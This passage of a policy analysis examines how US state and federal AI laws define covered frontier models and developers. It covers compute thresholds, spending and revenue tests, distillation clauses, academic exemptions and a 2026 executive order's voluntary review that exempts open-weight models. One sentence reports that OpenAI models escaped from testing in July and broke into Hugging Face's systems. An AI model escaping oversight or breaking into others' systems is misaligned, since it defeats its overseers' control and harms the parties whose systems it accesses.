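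More than 60 people and organizations commented on the draft. Everyone who discussed compute thresholds acknowledged significant flaws in them, though some thought them necessary and others wanted them rejected more firmly. Outside California, CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, questions whether training compute is a sufficient or even necessary test of risk under the EU's AI Act, and *Frontier AI Auditing* uses pre-training compute as its example of a proxy that went wrong.

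The report gives lawmakers a good method for choosing a threshold but doesn't propose a specific one. Its preference for several metrics would also make more work for small developers. With one high threshold, they could quickly confirm that the rule doesn't apply to them, but with several metrics they would have to check each way the rule could cover them.

### Covering companies by what they spend

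Ball and Ramakrishnan published their proposal three weeks later. It would cover companies instead of models, but with a measure specific to AI. Their sample text covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The term means work to train models on broad data with the express or foreseeable aim of giving them abilities comparable to human thinking across many tasks. They offer the $1 billion figure as an illustration, and lawmakers could instead count only spending on computing.

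The main attraction of covering the company is stability, because the companies at the frontier change less quickly than their models do. A legislator without technical training can also follow a spending figure more easily than a count of operations. A spending test avoids questions that lawmakers must settle under a compute threshold, such as whether failed runs count and how to treat a new model whose design came from an older, covered one. If states answered these questions differently, the same model could be covered in one state and not in another.

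A company test also removes the need to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, a problem that occupied California's legislators and the European Commission. A covered company could report regularly on dangerous abilities it had found in anything it was training, storing or running, and report major decisions in between. The duties could also cover risks that no single model creates, such as theft of a valuable training method or sabotage by an employee. If coverage instead depended on tests for dangerous abilities, a company could avoid it by not looking for them.

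Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high enough spending threshold will "obviously" leave out smaller companies, and that regulators with few experts should concentrate on the largest. They don't propose an exemption for open release, and most open-source developers wouldn't need one. Fine-tuners, universities and volunteer projects spend far less than a billion dollars a year, while Meta would be covered whether or not it published its weights. Even a company that trained seven models with 10^26 operations each in a year, at $139 million per run, would remain below the threshold if it had no other costs.

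A newly founded laboratory has no spending from the previous year, so the rule can cover it only on the basis of planned spending. A startup that raises $3 billion in January and intends to spend half of it by December would be covered before it had trained anything. A startup founded in October that planned to spend $900 million by the end of the year would not be covered until January, and then only if it planned to spend over $1 billion in the new year. The text doesn't define a plan, which Mozilla also complained about in the 2024 federal proposal. The uncertainty does less harm here because few volunteer projects could credibly plan to spend a billion dollars.

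The sample text doesn't mention affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan refer elsewhere to "closely related groups of entities" but leave the details to existing law, so a rich parent's spending doesn't automatically count toward a small lab's total. One objection is that a company could divide its research among several subsidiaries, each below the threshold. They reply that courts and regulators already deal with such schemes. Courts can disregard the separation between a company and its owner, labor law can treat connected firms as one employer, and banking regulators ask whether firms are under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect evasion to be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier. Their approach is reasonable for the largest companies, but a startup with a powerful investor would have to predict which of these tests applied to it. A short definition of control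 in the statute would serve such a startup better.

The working group's worry about covering rich companies with harmless models is less serious under this proposal than under a revenue test. A car maker with $100 billion in sales and a $50 million AI laboratory would be far below the threshold. A company could still spend a billion dollars on general-purpose models and produce nothing dangerous, but reporting would be a small burden for it and would give the government evidence that the models are harmless.

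Dangerous models from small firms are a harder problem for a company-based rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that such a rule might be inadequate if models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons. They suggest a separate company-based scheme if only a few firms make such models, and heavy investment in defenses if many do. They admit they have no "very good answer" for the remaining risks. They maintain that governments would still need to understand the companies at the frontier, whose models would be the first to show new kinds of behavior. This is a convincing reason to have a company-based rule, but the case for exempting small developers depends on their models staying fairly safe.

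Spending is also hard to measure, though the proposal discusses this less than the problems with measuring compute. Private companies don't usually publish their research budgets, and many use the same chips to train models and to serve customers. Identifying the "foreseeable aim" of a research project also requires judgment. A cloud provider can help verify a compute figure, but an auditor would have to decide how much of a company's engineering counts as research.

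Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a mixed test, which might cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and spend above a set amount each year. They see this as a sensible intermediate step, though it would bring back some of the difficulties of counting compute. Requiring both conditions is safer for open-source developers than using either test alone, but a rule that covers anyone who meets either condition is riskier. Several later bills in Congress include spending tests.

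### Who can change the definition

Any measure a law uses will eventually need revising. Heim and Koessler note that better training methods are a reason to lower a compute threshold, while cheaper chips are a reason to raise it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose regular reviews of the EU threshold, and according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* they recommend raising it to 10^26.

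In the United States, the question is also who has the legal power to make the change. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that a legislature's definition is harder to challenge in court, but passing a new statute is slow. An agency has more expertise and can usually act faster, but it normally has to publish a proposal, take and respond to comments, and wait 30 to 60 days after publishing the final rule before it takes effect. This process can take from a few months to several years, and White House review of an important rule typically adds months. An agency can skip some steps for good cause, as BIS did with a 2023 rule on chip exports to China, and Congress can shorten the process or set a deadline.

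The definition in a rule can become outdated, as happened with US export controls on supercomputers. In the 1990s the government defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon became that fast, and the Clinton administration had to revise the threshold repeatedly to avoid harming US manufacturers. Eventually the metric itself became obsolete, so the power to change the threshold would not have been enough to keep the controls working, and for several years they were ineffective at best.

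Courts now have more say over what an ambiguous statute means. Until 2024, under *Chevron* deference, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of such a statute. The Institute gives the example of a law on "small electric motors", which the Department of Energy read to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers objected to anything above 1 horsepower, but in 2011 a court deferred to the department. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so today a court would probably decide for itself which reading was better.

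Suppose Congress defined frontier models as those as capable as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, as an early version of SB 1047 did, but didn't authorize an agency to translate this into a compute figure each year. A developer could challenge any figure the agency chose. Congress can prevent this by giving the agency explicit authority over the definition. If it grants authority only over the compute figure, however, the agency may be unable to switch to another measure when training methods change.

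Giving an agency very broad authority has its own legal risks. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic or political significance. The Institute imagines an agency that has used a compute threshold for ten years and then adds a capability test to cover a new, efficient kind of AI. A skeptical court might find that even a general power to update the definition didn't clearly allow this. A separate doctrine limits how much lawmaking power Congress can give agencies. Congress currently has to provide only an "intelligible principle" to guide them, but the Supreme Court may make this requirement stricter.

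The Institute also describes a definition that would partly update itself by covering only models whose risks regulators don't yet understand. US toxic substances law similarly imposes special requirements on chemicals that are not on a government list. Models would leave the frontier category as officials became familiar with them, which could help people who modify older open models. But someone would still have to decide when a model had become familiar, and a small developer couldn't work that out by calculation.

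Letting an agency adjust the threshold is risky for small developers, because the agency could lower it enough to cover them. A fixed minimum in the statute, like SB 1047's $10 million for fine-tuners, gives them a limit they can rely on and still lets the agency adjust the threshold above it as the technology changes. But if dangerous models became cheap enough to fall below that minimum, only the legislature could extend the rule to them.

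## California, New York and Illinois, 2025 to 2026: computing power plus revenue

After the veto of SB 1047, state legislators kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but attached lighter duties to it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a shift in state bills from liability toward transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. Governor Newsom signed the most influential of these bills, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. New York enacted its RAISE Act in December, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

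California's SB 53, which New York later copied, first uses computing power to determine whether a developer has any duties, then uses revenue to determine how many. It has no exemption for open release, so whether it covers a small open-source developer depends entirely on how it counts computing power.

### The model's compute and the developer's own

Counsel Stack, a legal research site, reproduces the definitions. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, such a model and "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" on it as the threshold requires.

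The compute behind a base model therefore counts toward the model's total but not toward the total of whoever modifies it. Suppose a startup downloads an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and spends 10^23 operations fine-tuning it, which costs about $139,000 at two dollars per H100-hour:

model's total = 2 × 10^26 + 10^23 = 2.001 × 10^26 operations

startup's own total = 10^23 operations

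The fine-tuned model is a frontier model, because its total is twice the threshold. But the startup has used only a thousandth of the threshold, so it isn't a frontier developer and has no duties under SB 53.

A lawyer could still argue that the full 2 × 10^26 operations count as the startup's. The definition of a frontier developer refers to the "technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model, and these include the rule that counts the original training run. The argument is weak, because the condition concerns computing power that the person has used, and the startup never used the original developer's chips. This reading would also leave the condition with no effect, since every frontier model meets the specifications by definition, and courts try to avoid reading statutes that way.

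Another section of the law supports the startup. It directs the state to keep the definition of a frontier developer focused on developers of frontier models "who are themselves at the frontier". That wording implies that someone can develop a frontier model without being at the frontier, as the startup did. Legislators could remove the little doubt that remains by adding "not counting computation by anyone else".

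The definition also settles Mozilla's question about when an idea becomes a plan that a developer must report. A startup with a proposal and no money is not a frontier developer, because it hasn't begun training. A developer's intentions count only once a run has started, and its duties then apply from the first day instead of the day its total passes 10^26. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the test more loosely in its September 2025 analysis, as covering someone who "plans to train" a frontier model and has access to enough computing power. Anyone who can rent chips arguably has that access, so the statute is better for also requiring that training has begun.

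Adding up the computing power used in a developer's own training stages closes a loophole in the 2024 federal proposal, which could have let a lab treat main training and reinforcement learning as separate runs, each below the threshold.

But a company can still divide the work between two legal entities. If a parent company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and its subsidiary adds 4 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model, yet neither company has used 10^26. SB 53 defines "affiliate" but uses the term only when adding up revenue. Adding up affiliates' computing power as well would close this gap without affecting people who fine-tune an unaffiliated developer's model.

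People who merge, quantize or host models are in a similar position to the startup. Publishing weights counts as "deploying" a model, which SB 53 defines as making it available to others for use, modification or copying. But only frontier developers have duties when they deploy a model, so Hugging Face doesn't acquire any by hosting another company's frontier model.

### What each group has to do

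| Duty | Frontier developer below the revenue threshold | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
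| Protect safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| Give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns | No | Yes |

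A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only these developers face the civil penalty for breaking the reporting rules, which is up to $1 million per violation.

The basic facts are the developer's website and contact information, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A model card with these facts is enough. Even a volunteer group could write one in an afternoon, and most serious open releases already include this information.

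However, the list contains nothing about safety. If a small company trained a model above the threshold and published the weights, SB 53 would require it to disclose which languages the model supports but not how the model did on tests of help with biological weapons. The state would learn more only after an incident, and most reportable incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. Requiring a short summary of whatever safety tests the developer had run would add little burden for anyone who can afford 10^26 operations.

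A frontier developer must report critical incidents involving "its frontier models". It is unclear whether this includes an attack that uses a copy of its open-weight model after someone else has removed the safeguards. The developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so it isn't late if it can't see how people use its model and doesn't know about the attack. But if it reads about the attack in the news, it has to decide whether the altered copy is still its model.

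Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, had asked legislators to make clear in the bill that a developer's obligations do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. Legislators didn't do so. A full exemption would have gone too far for reporting, since the original developer may know things about the model that help investigators. A sentence limiting the duty to what that developer knows about the original model would have been enough.

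### How the bill changed in September 2025

Before the amendments of September 5, SB 53 applied only to "large developers", which had to pass the compute threshold and have more than $100 million in yearly revenue. The amendments raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and created the lower tier, which has no revenue requirement. The committee lists the new revenue threshold among the changes that narrowed the bill. It reduced the duties of companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, but the lower tier added duties for developers with less revenue. For example, a non-profit with $20 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 operations would have had no duties under the earlier text but has the basic ones under the law.

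The amendments also limited the duties to frontier models, which are those above the compute threshold. Under the earlier text, a large developer had to describe how it tested its foundation models of any size. Reporting an incident that involves a smaller model is now voluntary. This matters for open releases because companies often publish a family of models, and the small ones get most of the downloads. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, for example, took less than a hundredth of the threshold compute. A company in Meta's position can publish models of that size without a report for each, even if it also trains frontier models.

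The third change removed the California attorney general's power to update the definition by regulation. Earlier versions had included that power, though not to bring in developers with fewer resources or ones far behind the frontier. Under the final law, the Department of Technology makes recommendations every year, and only the legislature can act on them. An agency therefore can't bring a small developer under the law, but the state also can't respond quickly if efficient training makes the threshold obsolete.

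The business groups still objected to the revenue test, arguing that the bill should focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. They cited DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model, but it was a poor example because DeepSeek-V3 used only about a thirtieth of the compute threshold and would have been excluded whatever the company's revenue. The groups also wrote that SB 53 applied only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, but the bill also placed basic duties on all other developers above the compute threshold.

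### What revenue does well and badly

SB 53 tests compute first, so it mostly avoids one of the California working group's objections to company-size tests, which is that they cover rich companies that are only trying out AI. A car maker with $100 billion in sales has no duties unless it trains a frontier model itself. A small research lab inside a large corporate group likewise has no duties if it only fine-tunes models.

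The group also objected that such criteria miss small developers of powerful models. That objection still applies in a milder form, since small frontier developers have to report incidents but not test results. A laboratory can also raise billions of dollars before it sells anything, which is one reason some of the bills in Congress use spending instead of revenue.

Revenue is much easier to measure than the cost of a training run, which depends on whether chip rental is counted at advertised or actual prices. An accountant can find revenue in the company's books. Outsiders can check it for listed companies, though not reliably for private ones.

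The main practical weakness of the revenue test is timing. Suppose a frontier developer earns $300 million in 2025 and $600 million in 2026. It counts as below the revenue threshold throughout 2026, but on January 1, 2027 it becomes a large frontier developer and must have a published safety framework. It may not know this for certain until it has counted its December sales. The change is less abrupt than it would be with a single threshold, because the company already has the basic duties.

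Affiliates' revenue counts too. The law defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or indirectly, but sets no shareholding threshold for control. A startup with one dominant investor may therefore need legal advice, but only if it has already spent so much on training that the legal fees would be minor by comparison.

### New York's cost test and distillation clause

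New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to amend it. The signed version uses a test based on compute spending, as SB 1047 did, and has no revenue test. It also includes a clause on distillation that neither California bill contained.

Under that version, a model could count as a frontier model in two ways:

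1. Its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of more than $100 million.
2. Its developer made it by distilling a model that met the first test, at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

The duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning a person who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. Compute cost meant the cost of the final training run at published cloud prices, so falling prices would have weakened the law, as they would have weakened SB 1047.

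The distillation clause addressed the secret-teacher problem, in which a company keeps a large "teacher" model private and sells only a smaller "student" distilled from it. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a remedy with no minimum size, but New York set a minimum of $5 million, which kept hobbyists out. At $2 per H100-hour, $5 million pays for about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, whereas training an 8-billion-parameter model on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples costs less than $300.

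Even a company that spent $6 million on one distilled model would have had no duties. It would have had a frontier model, but its total spending would have been far below the $100 million required to be a large developer. The clause could mainly have affected two kinds of company. One was a large laboratory that distilled its own models. It was already a large developer, but the clause extended its duties to its bigger student models. The other was a company that never trained a frontier model from scratch but distilled other companies' models on a large scale, in one very expensive run or many smaller ones.

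The following cases compare the signed version with SB 53:

| Developer | SB 53 | RAISE Act as signed |
|---|---|---|
| A startup spends 10^23 operations fine-tuning an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 | No duties | No duties |
| A company spends $6 million distilling a frontier model once | No duties | No duties |
| A company spends $6 million on each of 20 models distilled from frontier models | No duties | Full duties |
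| A non-profit with $20 million in revenue trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations at $2 per chip-hour, or $167 million | Basic duties | Full duties |
| A car maker's subsidiary trains the same model at $1 per chip-hour, or $83 million | Full duties | No duties |

A company in the third row could have had trouble finding out that the law applied to it. Whether its students counted depended on the amount and cost of the compute used to train the teacher, which developers of closed models rarely publish. If the teacher had been an open model with a known parameter count and amount of training data, the company could have made the estimate itself. The clause also applied only to students with "similar or equivalent capabilities", and it is hard to say whether a small model that matches its teacher only in mathematics meets that test.

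In March 2026 New York replaced these definitions with ones modeled on California's. It dropped the two cost tests and the distillation clause and adopted the threshold of 10^26 operations and, for large frontier developers, $500 million in yearly revenue. The answers in the SB 53 column are therefore a good guide to New York as well. New York still differs from California in other ways, such as giving developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. The New York duties begin on January 1, 2027.

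The amendment made little difference to most open-source developers, since both versions left them out by a wide margin. It made the rule easier to check, because a distiller no longer needs to know anything about the teacher model. But it also made the private-teacher strategy work again, at least in part. A company that trains a teacher above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, but if it releases only the student, it never deploys a frontier model and so has no transparency report to publish. California partly addresses this by requiring large frontier developers to assess the risks of models they use internally and send summaries to the state. A smaller frontier developer would have to report only if an incident occurred.

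A better version of the clause would apply only to developers the law already covers, and would require them to report on any student model they distilled from their own frontier model at more than some minimum cost. These developers know how much compute the teacher model used, which removes the uncertainty. Nobody outside the frontier companies would have to think about the rule.

### Universities

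The RAISE Act as signed also exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they engage in academic research. No university was close to the thresholds, so the exemption added little protection for open science.

The exemption depends on the type of institution, so it leaves out most of the other groups that do open research. EleutherAI and the Arc Institute are non-profits, not universities. BLOOM had many academic contributors, but a company, Hugging Face, helped coordinate it, and the project as a whole had no accreditation. A startup that leaves a university with its model loses the exemption, and a company that trains a model jointly with a university isn't covered by the university's exemption. The words "to the extent" also mean a university could lose the exemption for a model it sells.

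An exemption for non-commercial research, whoever does it, would treat these groups more evenly. The EU's AI Act comes close to this by covering providers only if they supply the model in the course of a commercial activity. But in practice nobody there knows exactly where commercial activity begins, while a college's accreditation is easy to look up. With a threshold as high as 10^26, the simpler accreditation rule is probably good enough, because the groups it leaves out don't need an exemption yet.

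A revenue test makes an academic exemption more useful than it was under New York's original cost tests. Large research universities have far more than $500 million in revenue, much of it from tuition, grants and hospitals. California has no academic exemption, so if Stanford trained a model above the computing threshold, it would be a large frontier developer with the same duties as OpenAI. This would be partly reasonable, because a university's model can be as dangerous as a company's. But a university's hospital income has little to do with whether its computer science department needs a safety framework, and a non-profit laboratory with the same model and revenue below $500 million would have only the basic duties. Counting only revenue from AI would fix this, although companies would then have to decide which of their sales count as AI revenue.

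SB 53 also includes plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, preferably within the University of California. If the state ever made it large enough to train frontier models, whether the law covers academic developers would become a practical question.

### Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 adds a third state to this approach. KPMG (2026) describes it as based on the California and New York laws, and suggests that similar requirements in several states could become a national standard in practice if Congress doesn't act. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a wider consensus on published safety frameworks, including bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

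Because the state laws are similar, developers of open models don't have to learn a new test for each state. SB 53 also stops California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so none of them can set a lower threshold. But each state can amend its own law, so the three states' definitions could still diverge. California is the most likely to change its definitions first, because it has to reconsider them every year.

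### California's yearly review

The Department of Technology must send its first recommendations to the legislature by January 1, 2027. The law gives each definition an aim. "Frontier model" should apply to foundation models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers who are at the frontier themselves, and "large frontier developer" to those with ample resources. According to the California Department of Technology, it has to take into account

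- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, aligning with a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes,
- input from academics, industry, government bodies and the open-source community,
- how early a person can tell whether the law will cover them, preferably before training or deployment begins,
- how simple it is to work this out, and
- whether someone other than the developer can verify the answer.

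These are good criteria for anyone worried about over-inclusion, and three of them closely follow those Bommasani and colleagues used to compare thresholds. They favor compute over test scores, since a developer can estimate only compute in advance. The Assembly committee nevertheless expected that the department might recommend criteria based on a model's capabilities. The department could reconcile the two by keeping compute as the first test and using capabilities only to decide which developers above the threshold need the heavier duties. A fine-tuner would then never have to run a capability test to find out whether the law applied.

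Observers disagree about which way the threshold is likely to move. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the review as a protection against scope creep, since cheaper computing could bring more developers above 10^26. That would be a reason to raise the threshold. The committee noted that better training methods may reduce the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm, which would be a reason to lower it. Both trends are real, but because the law counts a developer's own compute, moderate changes in either direction would affect companies that train large models and not ordinary fine-tuners.

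The department collected comments from individuals and organizations until June 1, 2026, through an online form with a separate field for each of the three definitions. It said it might publish responses under respondents' names, but none are publicly available, so it isn't possible to tell whether the open-source community took part or what it asked for. The department had not filed its recommendations by early August, according to the state's register of agency reports, State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, and none are publicly known as of early December.

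The comments are partly out of date, because the form closed before July, when OpenAI models escaped from testing and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

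On November 18 the state's Government Operations Agency published a separate set of recommendations, written with advice from four outside experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists among them baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow" and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Taken literally, "all AI companies" would include every startup that fine-tunes a small open model, and few of them could pay for continuous outside testing. The agency may well have meant only frontier companies, since the rest of the announcement is about the most powerful models. But the phrase would cause trouble if it reached a bill without a definition.

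The first bill to follow was AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on December 7 and which would revise SB 53 and lower its compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*). Mowshowitz, who also wrote about SB 1047 as thezvi, supports the bill and expects its meaningful restrictions to apply only to frontier laboratories.

That is likely for now, but the margin for everyone else would be much smaller. A training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, and a university with a thousand H100s could finish one in under ten months, compared with about eight years for 10^26. A new open model with the size and training data of Llama 3.1 405B would be well above the threshold. Fine-tuners would still fall below it as long as the bill still counts only their own compute. If it counted the base model's compute instead, the startup with the $139,000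 fine-tune would become a frontier developer, and so would anyone who fine-tuned a large open model on a single rented machine.

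## The White House in 2026: exempting open models from review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, a little over 16 months after revoking President Biden's order. The new order invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Participation is voluntary, so this isn't strictly a reporting rule, but it still has to define which models it covers. The definition that officials reportedly chose uses neither training compute nor revenue, the two measures the states were combining, and it leaves out open-weight models.

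### What the order says

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that does well enough on them becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

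The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets a developer ask whether a model still in development qualifies, and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". An earlier version of the order allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The developer and the government choose the partners together, and the partners use their early access to make critical infrastructure more secure.

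Unlike the licensing proposals in Congress, the order doesn't require anyone to get permission. It specifies that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance for developing, publishing or distributing a model. The order doesn't mention open or closed models, so the exemption comes entirely from the framework.

### What is known about the framework

Officials finished the framework on schedule by August 1, a White House official confirmed to Semafor for *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. They went through it with invited companies on August 4 but did not plan to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on September 10. Outsiders' knowledge of its contents therefore comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

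Most of the detail comes from *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, The Wall Street Journal, 2026) and *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, Politico, 2026) separately confirmed the exemption.

| | Executive order (published) | Framework (from press reports) |
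|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that pass a classified threshold for cyber capabilities | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks |
| Open models | Not mentioned | Exempt, with no restrictions once released |
| Who decides or reviews | The NSA director decides which models qualify | Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review |
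| Review period | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | 30 days, with limits on the company's own access to the model |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The reports differ on the trigger and the exemption. Ramkumar describes the trigger as state-of-the-art ability in cybersecurity and hacking, measured by benchmarks. Axios reports a broader test of national security risk, and says the framework doesn't clearly define either that risk or "state-of-the-art". Under the broader wording, a closed model that could help someone make a biological weapon might count, even though the order's tests measure only cyber capabilities. Ramkumar also says the exemption covers only open models made by US companies, while Axios doesn't mention nationality.

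People familiar with the plan told Ramkumar that it would probably affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part. The review is voluntary on paper, but the largest companies are under pressure to participate. Executives considered it risky to skip the review, especially if a safety problem emerged later, and OpenAI delayed its latest models while officials completed the framework.

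### A test of release and ability

Every US definition described so far uses a quantity that a developer can estimate from its own records, such as operations, spending or revenue. The framework instead bases coverage on how a developer releases a model and how well the model performs, so it can cover a small company and exempt a very large one.

A capability test fixes a weakness of compute thresholds. A closed model trained as efficiently as DeepSeek's would use far fewer than 10^26 operations, but the government could still identify it by testing its hacking ability. Keeping the tests classified also makes it harder for a developer to train a model specifically to pass or fail them.

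The drawback is that developers can't tell on their own whether they are covered. They have to wait for test scores, as usual, and they can't see the threshold unless the government shares it. The order lets them ask, but that is much easier for a company with government contacts than for a startup that has never dealt with the NSA. Theresa Payton, a chief information officer under President George W. Bush, similarly said in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) that nobody has a good understanding of what would get a model into trouble.

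The reported definition can also cover people who build on open models. If a security startup downloads an open model, fine-tunes it to find software flaws, and sells access through its website without publishing the new weights, the result is a closed model. If that model is exceptionally good at hacking, it appears to meet the definition, however little the fine-tuning cost. A hobbyist who published the same fine-tune would be exempt. Neither would have duties under California's law.

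### Companies that do both

Many companies publish some models and keep others closed. Google, for example, releases open models that are less capable than its best closed ones, as Qiu and colleagues note. The reported definition applies to each model separately, so Google's strongest closed model could qualify for review while its open models would not. This is convenient for the company, but it also lets a developer publish a base model without review and submit only the version it has tuned for security work, even if users could tune the base model in much the same way.

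The exemption is also harder to apply than it sounds, because every model is closed before its release. During those 30 days, the weights of an "open" model are still on the developer's machines, and only a plan to publish them distinguishes it from a closed model. A developer could announce an open release, skip the review, and then offer the model only through its own service. This matters little for now because the framework is voluntary. A mandatory version would need a rule for plans that change, such as requiring a review before any closed use begins.

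The opposite case is a closed model that the government reviews in March and the developer releases for download in September. Reviewers may have tested it with the filters and monitoring on the developer's servers, which aren't included in the download. By Axios' account, the framework doesn't restrict open models once they are out. Officials could address this by also testing a copy with its safeguards removed, which is how Biden's order told agencies to think about dangerous capabilities, but it isn't publicly known whether they do.

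Some developers of open models might want a review. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), Fortune reports that companies working with open weights don't know whether they can submit a model. The order's wording would let them. Because the review is voluntary, an exemption does little for developers beyond relieving them of informal pressure to take part, and it may shut out those that want a review. Officials could avoid this by letting open developers opt in.

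### Foreign open models

The framework reaches foreign open models even less. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer, who calls the framework the wrong tool for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen because it relies on developers who want to cooperate with the US government. Exempting these models would therefore make little practical difference.

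The administration has considered other tools that could matter much more to the open-source ecosystem. According to Axios, one was an order in 2025 that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Another was the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would have cut off US access without a license. The order would have required hosting sites like Hugging Face to guarantee models they didn't make, and the Entity List could have affected many of the people behind the more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives. Neither group would have been a target, but even a carefully scoped reporting rule doesn't protect them from a trade measure.

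### Does the exemption make sense?

A publisher can't recall downloaded copies, which is a good reason not to give open developers duties that continue after release, such as monitoring users or shutting a model down. But the White House review takes place before release, when an open developer has as much control as a closed one. Being unable to recall copies is a reason to review open models at that stage, because a closed developer can later fix a problem the reviewers missed, while an open developer can't fix copies people have already downloaded. Another reason is that a published model's safeguards are easy to remove.

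Independent researchers do find problems by inspecting open weights, but they get the weights on the same day as everyone else, including criminals. This weakens another argument for the exemption, that the government doesn't need special access because anyone can inspect the weights. The order's early access is meant to give defenders a head start, and the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organizations that should get help. Defenders would most need that head start for an open model with exceptional hacking ability, and the exemption would leave them without one.

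TechCentral.ie considers competition with China the most likely reason for the exemption. If a review delays American open models, users can download Chinese ones instead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Axios that the administration seems to fear "a closed AI oligopoly" more than Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, thought the treatment of open models could also help Chinese companies. A delay of up to 30 days would be unwelcome to an American publisher, but it is much shorter than the several months by which Qiu and colleagues find that open models trail closed ones.

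That gap is a better argument for the exemption. Officials can already learn from reviews of the best closed models roughly what open ones will soon be able to do, which fits the NTIA's idea of a "policymaking runway". But a model several months behind isn't state-of-the-art, so the framework would leave it out even without an exemption. The exemption changes the result only for an open model that matches the best closed ones at hacking, and the argument doesn't apply to that model because it isn't behind.

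Officials may have noticed this, since they told companies at the August 4 meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), summarizing the American reporting, says open models might face review later if there were a breakthrough in their capabilities.

The exemption gives small developers certainty, since a volunteer group that publishes its weights knows it is exempt without taking a classified test. A compute threshold could provide the same certainty. If the framework covered only models that were above 10^26 operations *and* did exceptionally well at hacking, nearly all open developers could rule themselves out with a short calculation, and the most capable open releases would still be reviewed. However, the framework could miss an unusually efficient model, which the capability test was supposed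 to catch. A lower threshold, such as 10^25, would reduce that risk while still leaving out almost everyone who modifies models.

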